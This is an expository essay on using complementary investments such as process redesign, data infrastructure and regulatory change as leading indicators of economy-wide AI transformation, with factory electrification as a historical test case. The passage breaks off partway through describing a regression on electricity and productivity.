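# Complementary investments as leading indicators of transformative AI deployment

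## What complementary investments are and why they come before the gains

A complementary investment is money or working time that a firm or government spends to raise the return on a technology, apart from what it spends on the technology itself. Examples include rearranging a factory floor around electric motors and retraining clerks when an office computerizes. Economists who study electricity and computing have found that these investments can cost far more than the equipment, and that economy-wide productivity gains tend to follow them. Forecasters may therefore be able to use complementary investment as a leading indicator, a measure that tends to move before the event being forecast, to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will change the whole economy.

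Suppose an insurance company buys a licence for an AI system to handle motor claims. It then discovers that its past claims sit in three databases that disagree about dates and policy numbers, so it pays people to reconcile them. Claims used to pass from a clerk to an assessor to a supervisor, and now someone has to decide which claims the system settles alone, which go to a person, and who checks a sample of the claims it settles. The assessors need training in how the system fails. The legal department will not approve the launch until it knows who is liable for a wrongful refusal. All of this work is a complement to the licence, and a competitor that bought the same licence would still have to do all of it.

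Earlier business software shows how large complementary investments can be relative to spending on the technology itself. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) cites a 1998 survey of enterprise resource planning projects, which install company-wide software for orders, stock and accounts. A typical project cost $20.5 million to start up. Computer hardware took less than 4 percent of that, and software licences and development took another 16 percent. The remaining $16 million or so paid for things like consultants to design new business processes and train workers to use the system. The survey left out the time of the firm's own employees, including top managers, so the full share of complementary investments was higher still.

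### General-purpose technologies and their complements

Most purchases need little complementary investment. A delivery firm that replaces its vans with slightly more efficient ones has little to rearrange. Complements matter most for general-purpose technologies, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described in 1995 as technologies that most industries can use, that keep improving, and that prompt further inventions by their users. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* that AI potentially meets all three criteria.

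The economic historians David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, noticed that other scholars' lists of general-purpose technologies had come to include lasers, the internet and the factory system, and doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions. The label "general-purpose technology" is therefore a poor guide to when AI's gains will come. According to Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, Bresnahan has since argued that the bottleneck for AI lies in what its users invent around it rather than in the technology.

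Two things are complements when doing more of one raises the return on doing more of the other. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organizations, takes this definition from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. The insurer's claims system and clean data are complements because each is worth more with the other. Firm-level evidence suggests the same is true of computers and decentralized decision-making. Brynjolfsson and Hitt report that firms in the top half for both were on average 5 percent more productive than firms that were above average on only one. This comparison helps to rule out the explanation that some managers buy computers and reorganize at the same time because they like anything new, since that would not make the combination more productive. It is still possible that well-run firms do both and would have been more productive anyway.

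Much complementary investment goes into lasting assets that have no physical form, such as software, training, procedures and know-how. Economists call these assets intangible capital. In *Intangible Assets*, Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002) treat skills, organizational structures, processes and culture as factors of production alongside ordinary capital and labour. Organizational capital is the part of intangible capital made up of a firm's structure, management practices and routines. The insurer's reconciled database and its rule about which claims go to a person are both intangible capital, and the rule is also organizational capital.

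Accountants mostly treat this spending as a running cost, like electricity. In the software projects above, the companies expensed almost all of the upfront cost, even though their managers expected it to pay off over several years. National statisticians have largely done the same. The result is unmeasured investment, meaning spending that creates lasting assets but is counted as a current cost or left out of the statistics.

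### Why the complements take time

An inferior way of working can survive for a long time if it is cheaper to keep than to replace. David and Wright argue that American factories were slow to electrify before the 1920s largely because plants built for water and steam power still ran and were unprofitable to scrap. An insurer with a fifteen-year-old claims system that still works faces the same calculation.

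Practices also come in clusters, which makes it hard to change them one at a time. Brynjolfsson and Hitt retell the case of a large maker of medical products, under the pseudonym MacroMed, that invested heavily in computer-integrated manufacturing so that it could offer more variety. It also abolished piece rates, let workers schedule the machines, and encouraged more teamwork. The results still fell well short of what management wanted because the line workers had kept their old habits in good faith, and the new machines were flexible enough to be run much like the old ones. One worker explained that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine for changeovers. That had been sound advice on the old equipment, but on the new equipment it wasted the flexibility the company had paid for and left piles of half-finished stock.

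Management eventually moved the equipment to a new site with handpicked young employees who had little experience of the old practices. Productivity rose so much that managers ordered black paint for the factory windows to stop competitors from looking in. Those competitors could have bought similar machines, but they lacked the learning, which was the larger investment.

The case complicates forecasting because a firm that changes only some of its practices can lose more from conflicts between the new practices and the old ones than it gains from the technology. Early spending on complements may therefore coincide with worse results, even in a firm that will later make large gains.

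The last cause of delay is that somebody has to invent the new way of working, and the vendor usually can't. In 2025 the consultancy KPMG took the AI assistant that SAP sells alongside its business software and applied it to KPMG's own record of past system migrations. According to Castellacci, that record ran to 200,000 pages of internal documentation plus terabytes of material from earlier projects. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around ninety minutes a day. KPMG's work was to judge which of three million documents the assistant should have, and it trained no model. The example comes from a World Economic Forum collection, and such collections probably lean towards successes, so the size of the gain may not be typical, though the division of labour between vendor and user probably is. Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein called the user's part co-invention when they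 documented it for business computing in 1996. They found that its cost rises with how complex and unusual the application is, and that off-the-shelf tools do little to reduce it, because it depends on knowledge of the user's own processes and data.

AI may shorten some of these delays. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, an OpenAI tool that carries out multi-step coding and office tasks. The paper suggests that new methods could spread faster than in earlier transitions, since electrification often meant rebuilding plants while a worker can try out a new AI workflow at little cost. Codex users can save instructions for a recurring task as a reusable "skill", and in the paper's data the share of active users who invoked one in a given week rose from 5.4 percent on March 1, 2026 to 26.6 percent on June 11.

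All of these authors work for OpenAI, as staff or contractors, but the argument is reasonable as far as it goes. It addresses the cost of replacing old equipment. It applies much less to clusters of habits, since MacroMed's machines were flexible from the start and it was the workers who took time to adapt. Cheap experiments also don't speed up a legal department.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists look for the payoff from a new technology in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Nobody observes TFP directly. Statisticians take the growth of output and subtract the growth of the inputs, weighting each input by its share of income. Suppose that capital earns 40 percent of income and grows by 3 percent in a year, labour earns 60 percent and grows by 1 percent, and output grows by 3 percent:

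- Growth of combined inputs: 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.8%
- Growth of TFP: 3.0% − 1.8% = 1.2%

Now suppose that firms move some staff from customer work to redesigning processes and cleaning data, so that measured output grows by only 2.5 percent. Inputs are the same as before, so measured TFP growth drops to 0.7 percent. The economy has produced as much as it otherwise would have, but half a percentage point of the growth went into assets that the statistics leave out.

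Some years later, the redesigned processes start to raise output. Output then grows faster than the counted inputs can explain, because uncounted assets are contributing to it, and measured TFP growth overshoots the true figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the measurement error, which first dips and then climbs. The error disappears once the uncounted assets reach a steady state, even though firms keep investing in them. In the 2021 version of their paper, they estimated that US TFP at the end of 2017 was about 15.9 percent higher than the official figure, after adjusting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software.

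People also use "J-curve" in a slightly different sense, to mean a real fall in performance while a firm adjusts. MacroMed went through one, and many early users of AI in industry apparently did too. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, cites 2025 microdata from the US Census Bureau in which production suffered at first and then improved for most firms. This evidence is second-hand and covers only industrial uses. The distinction between the two senses matters because better statistics would remove the measurement error but not the real disruption.

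A forecaster can't tell from weak productivity figures whether a technology still lacks the complementary investments it needs or would disappoint even with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility as a rival explanation for the slow growth of the 2010s, and they associate it with the economist Robert Gordon. Spending on the complements might help distinguish the two, because firms have little reason to keep rebuilding themselves for years around something that doesn't work. That spending is evidence but not proof, since many large computing projects have failed.

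### Four kinds of complementary investment

Four kinds of complement are worth separating, because different people pay for them and they leave different traces.

Process redesign means changing the steps, hand-offs and checks of a piece of work to suit the technology. An early AI example comes from OpenAI, where Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6 percent of Codex users had five or more agents running at once at some point in the week before June 11, 2026. Someone who works like that spends much of the day assigning tasks and reviewing results. OpenAI's staff know the models well and have no limits on how much they use them, so the company's practices are at best a preview of changes elsewhere.

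Organizational restructuring goes further and changes who decides, who reports to whom, and which jobs exist. The insurer might replace the layer of supervisors who signed off every claim with a small team that audits the system. Johnston and colleagues expect this kind of restructuring as jobs shift towards directing and checking agents, and expect it to affect team composition, hiring and career ladders. Their expectation is a projection, because their data cover only the use of a tool.

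Data infrastructure work means organizing and storing an organization's records so that software can use them safely, as in KPMG's sorting of its archive. A firm can also build such infrastructure long before it has AI in mind. Firms that hired more remote workers in 2021 and 2022 later showed higher adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), according to *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), which measures adoption by mentions of generative AI tools or skills in job postings. When companies talked to investors, they linked both remote work and generative AI to investments in data, cloud access and security. The proposed explanation is that firms could reuse part of what they had built for remote work, which made AI cheaper to introduce. The evidence is descriptive, and firms that took up remote work quickly may just be quick to adopt new things. If the explanation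 is right, data spending can give forecasters a very early signal, but much of that spending may have nothing to do with AI.

Regulatory adaptation means writing or revising rules, standards and approval procedures so that people can lawfully use the technology, and the work firms do to comply. Governments pay for much of it. Britain has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a register in which public bodies publish records of the algorithmic systems they use, and the US government keeps an inventory of AI uses in its agencies, which had 3,611 entries when Castellacci analysed it. Designing these schemes and filling in the entries takes work that doesn't improve the models themselves. Regulatory adaptation counts as a complement only where it lets an organization use AI in a way it otherwise couldn't or wouldn't. A rule that only adds paperwork lowers the return. During electrification,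 political changes freed American utilities from most municipal regulation and helped them raise money for regional networks.

### Adoption, redesign and transformation

Adoption means any use of a technology by a firm or a worker, whether or not the work around it changes. Surveys report it more often than any other measure, but the rate depends on the question asked. In a 2026 study by Bick and coauthors, cited by Castellacci, 7 percent of American firms reported using AI to produce goods or services, while 17 percent reported using it in at least one business function.

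Adoption can also rise a long way without much redesign of work. In a field experiment by Dillon and coauthors, workers given a generative AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, especially on email, but the researchers found little sign that the amount or mix of their tasks had changed. People who adopt the same product can use it very differently. Among Codex users in outside organizations, 67.4 percent never ran two agents at once during one week in June, compared with 10.7 percent at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues point out that if only the model's capability mattered, patterns of use should look similar wherever the same model is available. They attribute the difference to context, such as access to the right files, management expectations, skills and review procedures.

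Transformative deployment is much larger than either. It means AI use that has reorganized production in many industries, enough to raise economy-wide productivity growth above its recent range. KPMG and a few hundred other firms can rework how they handle system migrations without moving any national statistic.

Forecasters of transformative AI deployment can get adoption figures early, but these are weak evidence of whether work is changing. Productivity figures arrive late and may understate the gains during the years when a forecast would be most useful. Complementary spending falls between the two in time. Forecasters still need to know which of its four kinds they can see early enough and trust.

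## Defining the event and the tests an indicator must pass

People who say that AI will "transform the economy" may have different events in mind. Some mean that an industry such as software or customer service will become much more productive. Others mean that productivity growth will pick up across the economy, as it did in the United States in the 1920s and from 1995 to 2004, or that growth will rise beyond anything on record. A forecaster has to choose one, because an indicator that predicts one event well may be useless for another.

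### Three events with different warning signs

A gain in a single industry is the easiest to foresee. Baily (2026) reports that field tests found generative AI improved productivity in writing, computer programming and answering call-centre enquiries, so call centres might well benefit early. Firms in one industry can copy a few leaders, so the warning is likely to be short, and the forecaster mostly needs to watch those leaders.

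The effect on national figures would be small, though. An industry that produces 5 percent of output and raises its productivity growth by 4 percentage points adds about 0.2 points to the national rate. To add 0.7 points, industries that make up 35 percent of output would each have to raise their productivity growth by 2 points.

In the United States, annual productivity growth has recently risen from about 1.5 to 2.2 percent. Syverson (2026) calculates that if the rise lasted, output per person would be 7 percent higher after a decade than otherwise, and calls this substantial but hardly unprecedented. Before AI can cause an economy-wide acceleration like this, firms in many industries have to redesign their work, which probably takes years. Forecasters therefore get a longer warning, but they need indicators that cover most of the economy.

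In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) set out this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and gave such AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like.

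Later work put numbers on the definition. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal require TFP growth of at least three to five times its historical average. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set the threshold at a year in which world output exceeds its previous maximum by 30 percent, a rate at which output would double in under three years. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

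The indicators for explosive growth have little to do with process redesign. Karnofsky's more detailed definition includes AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers. AI could meet that condition while most firms still worked as they always had. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's models treats AI systems as workers that people can build by investing. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year in this model if

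cost of building one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a rough guess at how much computation a human brain does. A saving rate of 20 percent would then be enough. They also find that delays of a few years in turning investment into AI workers lower the growth rate only slightly. On this account a forecaster should watch the cost of AI that can replace a whole worker, and the amount that people invest in it.

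Economists have also looked for early signs in national data. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested whether growth was about to take off and concluded that it was not. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows six indicators that Nordhaus proposed in 2021, including a rising share of income going to capital and a rising ratio of capital to output. The Lab cautions that such changes are consistent with a takeoff but don't prove that one is coming.

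### Why the economy-wide acceleration is the working definition

Transformative deployment means an economy-wide acceleration that comes from AI. Complementary investment is a better guide to this event than to explosive growth, which has never happened, so nobody can check what investment came before it. Electricity and computers are poor substitutes for that missing precedent. Most of the evidence about complements comes from the second and third industrial revolutions, to which they belong. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history and found that these two revolutions changed them far less than the first did. Gains within a single industry have plenty of precedents, but they can happen many times without the wider economy speeding up.

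A growth figure alone isn't enough to establish whether the event has occurred. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes Brynjolfsson's bet with Robert Gordon that US productivity growth in private business outside farming will average more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 to 2029. The outcome will be easy to check, but Brynjolfsson could win without any help from AI. Syverson notes that the recent acceleration began while AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and when Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusual rates. AI may be contributing by now, and this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

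Transformative deployment requires reorganized production as well as faster growth that lasts for several years. If growth sped up most in the industries that reorganized most, that would be good evidence of a link between the two.

### How other forecasters judge their indicators

Economists who forecast recessions have been grading indicators for a long time. Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, reviewed 122 American data series and gave each a mark out of 100 on six criteria. Their worked example is new orders for durable goods, such as machinery and cars:

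| Criterion | What earns a high mark | Weight | Mark for durable-goods orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | A key role in the business cycle and broad coverage | 20% | 75 |
| Statistical adequacy | Sound collection methods and a long, consistent record | 20% | 72 |
| Conformity | Rising in expansions, falling in recessions, and no extra swings | 20% | 88 |
| Timing | A consistent lead or lag | 20% | 84 |
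| Currency | Prompt publication | 10% | 80 |
| Smoothness | Changes of direction that are rarely noise | 10% | 60 |

Orders have a weighted average score of 78, against 62 for all the series. They had risen in all nine expansions on record and fallen in all nine recessions, but lost some marks for a downturn in January 1951 that no recession followed. They led recessions by a median of eight months, but the lead varied so much (its standard deviation was ten months) that Moore and Shiskin gave them no marks for consistent timing before recessions. Even one of the best indicators of its day could suggest that a recession was coming but gave little information about when it would start.

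Moore and Shiskin admit that their weights are arbitrary. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) rely less on such judgments to predict currency collapses. They set a threshold for each indicator and count every month beyond it as a signal. A signal is good if a crisis follows within 24 months and a false alarm otherwise.

A lower threshold catches more crises but produces more false alarms, so the chosen threshold is the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. This ratio is the share of quiet months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one. Its inverse is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a signal appears when the event is coming as when it is not.

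Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, applied the method to 87 currency crises. The best monthly indicator was the real exchange rate, which shows whether a currency has become expensive after adjusting for prices. Its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.22, so a signal was about 4.5 times as common before a crisis as at other times. The chance of a crisis within the window was about 27 percent overall and 62 percent after a signal.

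Yet this indicator gave no warning before 42 percent of the crises. Edison (2000), working at the US Federal Reserve, rebuilt the system with more countries and indicators in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* The real exchange rate again ranked first on the ratio of good signals to noise, but fifteenth on the share of crises it predicted. Edison concluded that such systems are useful for diagnosis but often miss crises and predict ones that don't happen.

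### Five tests for an investment indicator

An indicator based on complementary investment should change before transformative AI is deployed, be specific to redesign, be costly to fake or reverse, be published promptly, and have a known record of false alarms.

An indicator moves first if the spending rises before productivity growth does, by a reasonably steady interval. But because of the productivity J-curve, the acceleration appears in official figures later than it starts. An indicator that seems to lead by six years may have led the true change by only three or four.

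Specificity is harder to establish. Spending on AI licences rises whenever more firms adopt AI, so it gives a forecaster little information beyond an adoption survey. One way to check an indicator is to compare industries with similar adoption rates and see whether it still identifies the ones that are changing how they work.

An indicator can also track something other than the event it is meant to predict. The Institute for International Economics' *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* (2000) reports that the extra interest investors demanded on risky countries' debt gave little warning of the Asian financial crisis of 1997. One likely reason is that investors expected a rescue, in which case the interest rates reflected the rescuer's finances rather than the borrowers'. Data spending has a similar weakness, because a company may be spending to prepare for remote work or a privacy law rather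 than for AI.

The test of cost matters more for AI than for the business cycle. Moore and Shiskin gave durable-goods orders full marks for their reporting system, because manufacturers filed the reports for statistical purposes only and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Executives have a reason to exaggerate how far AI has changed their company, because investors are listening. They can mention AI on an earnings call for free, but closing the old claims department, retraining its staff and scrapping the old software is expensive and hard to reverse. Firms that are merely curious will seldom do this, which reduces false alarms, though some firms that do it will still have made an expensive mistake.

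Moore and Shiskin thought a business-cycle series that appeared five or six months late was of little use. Forecasters of AI deployment can tolerate longer delays if the lead is several years, but they should subtract the delay from the lead. Moore and Shiskin did this for the rate at which factories took on workers, which turned four months ahead of a similar series on job placements. Smoothing the erratic monthly figures used up one month of that lead and waiting for publication used up another, leaving two useful months. If redesign spending leads deployment by three years, statisticians publish it 18 months late, and averaging two years of data adds another year of delay, the forecaster has only six months of warning.

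An indicator has a known false-alarm record if someone has counted the times it rose and no transformation followed. A forecaster needs that count to turn a signal into a probability.

### What one signal is worth

Here is the calculation with invented numbers, which are illustrative only. Suppose that a forecaster gives transformative deployment within some fixed period a prior probability of 10 percent, meaning the probability before seeing the signal. A certain kind of redesign spending then passes its threshold. This happens in 60 percent of cases where transformation is coming and 20 percent of cases where it isn't. Out of 1,000 such situations:

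| | Transformation follows | It does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal appears | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| No signal | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The signal appears 240 times and is right 60 times, so the probability of the event after seeing it, called the posterior, is 25 percent. The likelihood ratio, 60% ÷ 20% = 3, gives the same answer. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25 percent.

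If the signal doesn't appear, the probability falls to 40 ÷ 760, or about 5 percent. If it does appear, the probability more than doubles from 10 percent, but transformation is still unlikely. An indicator as good as the real exchange rate was for currency crises would raise a 10 percent probability only to about 34 percent, so forecasters want several signals that don't all share the same flaws.

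### Too few cases, and all of them successes

Kaminsky and her co-authors had dozens of crises to learn from, while forecasters of AI deployment have only a handful of general-purpose technologies. An indicator that was unrelated to the business cycle and moved the right way half the time would rise in nine expansions out of nine only once in 512 tries, which is roughly the probability of 0.002 that Moore and Shiskin calculated for durable-goods orders. With three past technologies, the chance of a perfect record by luck is one in eight. A forecaster who tries four unrelated indicators has about a 41 percent chance that at least one will look perfect.

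Estimates of lead time are also less reliable when they come from few events. Moore and Shiskin found that unemployment among married men had started to rise an average of 15 months before business peaks, but that average came from two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. The much longer record of the total unemployment rate suggested that the typical lead was closer to four months.

The way the cases were chosen is a bigger problem than their number. Economists call something a general-purpose technology only after firms have adopted it widely and built further innovations on it, so the list leaves out technologies that firms reorganized around without benefit. The list can therefore show how often heavy complementary spending came before a transformation, which is the left-hand column of the table. It can't fill in the right-hand column, which includes the false alarms, the cases where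 heavy spending was not followed by a transformation.

Edison faced a milder version of this problem, since studies of currency crises usually include only countries that have had at least one. Edison judged that the bias should be small in a large and varied sample, but that reasoning does not apply to a sample of three or four technologies.

Forecasters can get more cases by counting each industry or country separately, including those where the spending came to nothing. These cases aren't independent, because industries in one country share the same booms. They are also better evidence about industry gains than about the whole economy. A good reason to expect the indicator to predict the event also helps. Moore and Shiskin gave little weight to any series, however good its record, unless it represented an activity with a key role in the business cycle. There is a stronger case that redesign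 plays such a role than there is for most things a forecaster could count.

The false-alarm rate will remain partly a guess, so trying several values is better than settling on one. In the example above, a rate of 5 percent would have given a posterior of 57 percent, and a rate of 40 percent would have given 14 percent. A rate of 60 percent, the same as the share of true cases in which the spending passes its threshold, would have left the forecast at 10 percent.

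## Testing the indicators on the electrification of factories

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and by 1929 electric motors made up 78 percent of the capacity for driving machines. Manufacturing productivity grew slowly for most of that time, then very fast in the 1920s. Electrification is therefore a good case for trying the five tests of an investment indicator.

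### From one shaft to many motors

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reconstructs the change from the accounts of engineers who worked through it. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and belts, and thousands of drip oilers that workers had to fill.

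The first electric factories kept nearly all of this. Owners replaced the engine with a motor and left the shafts where they were. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Electricity let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but it did not change the work inside.

In the 1890s some manufacturers moved to group drive, in which a separate motor turned a short shaft for each group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting. A factory with group drive could shut down one department while the others ran, and it could put workshops in wings that were hard to reach with belts. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent.

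Unit drive replaced the shafts with a motor on each machine. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, while a shared motor only had to meet the group's average load plus a margin. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines. Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common system during the late 1910s and the 1920s. The evidence for this date is indirect, since nobody collected comprehensive data on which system factories used.

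### Why the gain came from layout and flow

Saving coal could not have transformed manufacturing. Fuel for generating electricity usually made up between 0.5 and 3 percent of the cost of a product, so a factory that cut its coal use by a quarter lowered its total costs by 0.75 percent at most. Even with equipment, labour and materials included, driving the machines probably accounted for about 5 percent of total cost.

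The gains in output were much larger. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent, and sometimes by more, after they installed electric drive, without adding space, machines or workers. S. M. Vauclain, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, would have chosen electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the shafts.

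Most of the gain came from where the machines stood and how work moved between them. Once the shafts were gone, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the operations, so materials travelled less far. Cranes could run where belts had hung and speed up the loading of heavy pieces, which often took longer than cutting them. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. Workers could carry portable tools to a large workpiece, and a motor failure stopped one machine instead of a whole department. According to David and Wright, unit drive also made single-storey factories practical, with lighter walls that no longer had to support the shafting.

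Crocker's figures came from firms that had chosen to convert and were pleased with the result, so they probably overstate what a typical factory gained. They are still useful because they show that engineers understood the source of the gain about twenty years before it appeared in national statistics.

Redesigning factories also required suitable machines, which other firms had to develop. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their product lines for unit drive, but the engineer F. B. Duncan complained that machine tools still needed a complete redesign around the motor. A 1928 textbook described the built-in motor as only a trend.

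### The figures from 1899 to 1929

These figures come from Devine, who took the output and capital indexes from the economist John Kendrick. The indexes all start at 100 in 1879.

| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of drive capacity | under 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| Power capacity per unit of capital | 74.9 | 76.0 | 70.5 | 96.2 |
| Output per hour worked | 146.2 | 166.5 | 186.6 | 321.5 |
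| Output per unit of capital | 69.9 | 59.4 | 48.9 | 74.5 |

Output per hour rose by 14 percent in the first decade, 12 percent in the second and 72 percent in the third. Output per unit of capital rose by half after falling for forty years. David and Wright estimate that TFP in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919 and by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

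The acceleration was also broad, with TFP growth speeding up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The exception was transportation equipment, which includes cars, and its TFP growth failed to speed up only because it had already been exceptionally fast in the previous decade. Henry Ford's Highland Park plant, which used both group and unit drive, had come into full operation just before the First World War. A forecaster looking for an early industry would have found one in transportation equipment.

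Over the 1920s, TFP rose by about 22 percent in the private economy as a whole, compared with 76 percent in manufacturing and 14 percent in farming.

### What a forecaster would have seen

Suppose forecasters in 1905, 1915 and 1922 wanted to know whether electricity was about to raise productivity across manufacturing, and had the census figures for 1899, 1909 and 1919 respectively. The table gives each forecaster's readings for four possible indicators.

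| Indicator | 1905 | 1915 | 1922 | Timing relative to the surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors' share of drive capacity | Under 5% | 25% | 53% | Led, but the lead depends on the threshold |
| Power capacity per unit of capital | 75, flat | 76, flat | 71, the lowest since 1879 | Coincided, as far as ten-year data show |
| New plants designed around electricity | Scattered examples | More examples, including Highland Park | Most new cotton mills in North Carolina | Probably led, but nobody kept a national count |
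| Regional electric utilities | Small, with most factory motors running on power made on site | Capacity has just overtaken all other industrial generation | 57% of motor capacity runs on purchased power | Led, perhaps by about five years |

The motor count rose first, but it is a poor guide to timing. Motors went from under 5 percent of drive capacity in 1899 to 25 percent in 1909, yet output per hour grew no faster in the next decade than it had in that one. A forecaster who treated 25 percent as the signal would have waited about ten years for growth to surge. A threshold of 50 percent would have worked much better, but forecasters had no reason to choose it in advance. The count also did not distinguish motors that turned the old shafts from motors on individual machines, so it measured only adoption. In 1905, a forecaster who combined it with Crocker's reports might easily have expected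 the transformation within a few years.

Power capacity per unit of capital is much more specific, because unit drive needed a lot of extra motor capacity. The ratio barely moved from 1889 to 1909, when factories were mostly using motors to turn shafts, so it would have given no false alarm in those years. It then rose by 36 percent between 1919 and 1929. But productivity growth accelerated in the same decade, and figures ten years apart are too coarse to show whether the ratio rose first.

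The ratio would have done worst in 1922, when a forecaster would have concluded from a reading of 71 that factories were redesigning less than ever. The forecaster couldn't have calculated it then, since Kendrick didn't publish the capital estimates until 1961. The ratio climbed to 131 by 1937, but about half of that rise came from the capital stock shrinking during the Depression.

The evidence on new plants consists mostly of individual cases. Trade journals described very large electrified factories in the 1890s, but a forecaster could not have known what share of new buildings they represented. The closest thing to a count is in *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025), which uses state reports on cotton mills in North Carolina. Electricity became the main power source in new mills before it did in mills overall, and after 1915 the overwhelming majority of new mills used it.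 Only 19 of the 136 mills that opened after 1919 did not use electricity. Three of those 19 had bought an old factory, and five were in towns with no electrified mills.

A new mill has no old equipment to write off, so its choice shows what the technology is worth to someone starting afresh. This makes the choices of new firms a better early signal than the average across all firms. They are still not the ideal indicator, because a new mill with electric power could have installed group drive.

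### Utility regulation as a complement

The spread of regional utilities was the clearest signal available in 1915. Most factories with motors had been making their own electricity, which suited large firms that could afford a power plant. Many small manufacturers rented space in a large building and bought power from its shaft. Utilities could serve these firms cheaply only if they grew, because larger steam turbines cost less per unit of capacity, and turbines became the utilities' main source of power around 1917. To grow, utilities needed more customers and longer lines, and town governments controlled many of the franchises.

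States took over most of the regulation of utilities, and holding companies raised money for networks that covered many towns. Some utilities also helped customers redesign their work. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and provide the engineering for free, because productivity gains from unit drive did not come automatically.

According to David and Wright, electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when electricity rates fell substantially in real terms and utilities' generating capacity overtook that of isolated industrial plants. Between 1909 and 1919, the share of factory motor capacity that ran on purchased power rose from 36 to 57 percent.

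This indicator passes several of the tests. Power stations and transmission lines are expensive and hard to reverse, and a forecaster could have checked electricity rates without waiting for a census. It is weak on specificity, because street lighting and trams were the main sources of demand for purchased power in many places, and a mill could buy power from a utility and keep using its line shafts. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule that lets many firms use a system that only a few could use before.

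The lead time is also uncertain. Annual figures on output per hour show trend growth of 1.5 percent from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1 percent from 1919 to 1929, but these trends do not cover the war years in between. The utilities led by about five years if the acceleration began in 1919, but by two or three years at most if it began during the war.

Britain provides a rough check on what happens without this complement. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) cites David and Wright's argument that British productivity growth lagged behind America's in the 1920s because British industrial districts had less access to cheap purchased power. A comparison between two countries can't exclude other explanations, but the difference is in the expected direction.

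### Was there really a delay of decades?

The economist Paul David's 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, made the slow arrival of electricity's benefits famous and explained it by the time factories needed to replace old plants and learn new methods. Fiszbein and colleagues argue instead that electricity was too expensive or unavailable for most factories, and that the gains came quickly where it was cheap.

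To test this, they used census data from 1890 to 1940 on 142 industries in 134 urban areas, which covered between a third and a half of American manufacturing. Electricity was cheaper near hydroelectric plants, and it was worth more to industries that used a lot of power, such as flour milling and ice making. So they estimated, separately for each census year:

growth in output per worker since 1890 = γ × (industry's horsepower per unit of output in 1890) × (hydropower within 70 km: 1 if yes, 0 if no) + industry effect + county effect + error

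The industry effect removes anything that helped an industry everywhere, such as a new kind of furnace, and the county effect removes anything that helped every industry in a county, such as a good harbour. The coefficient γ then measures whether power-hungry industries pulled further ahead of other industries in counties with cheap electricity than elsewhere.

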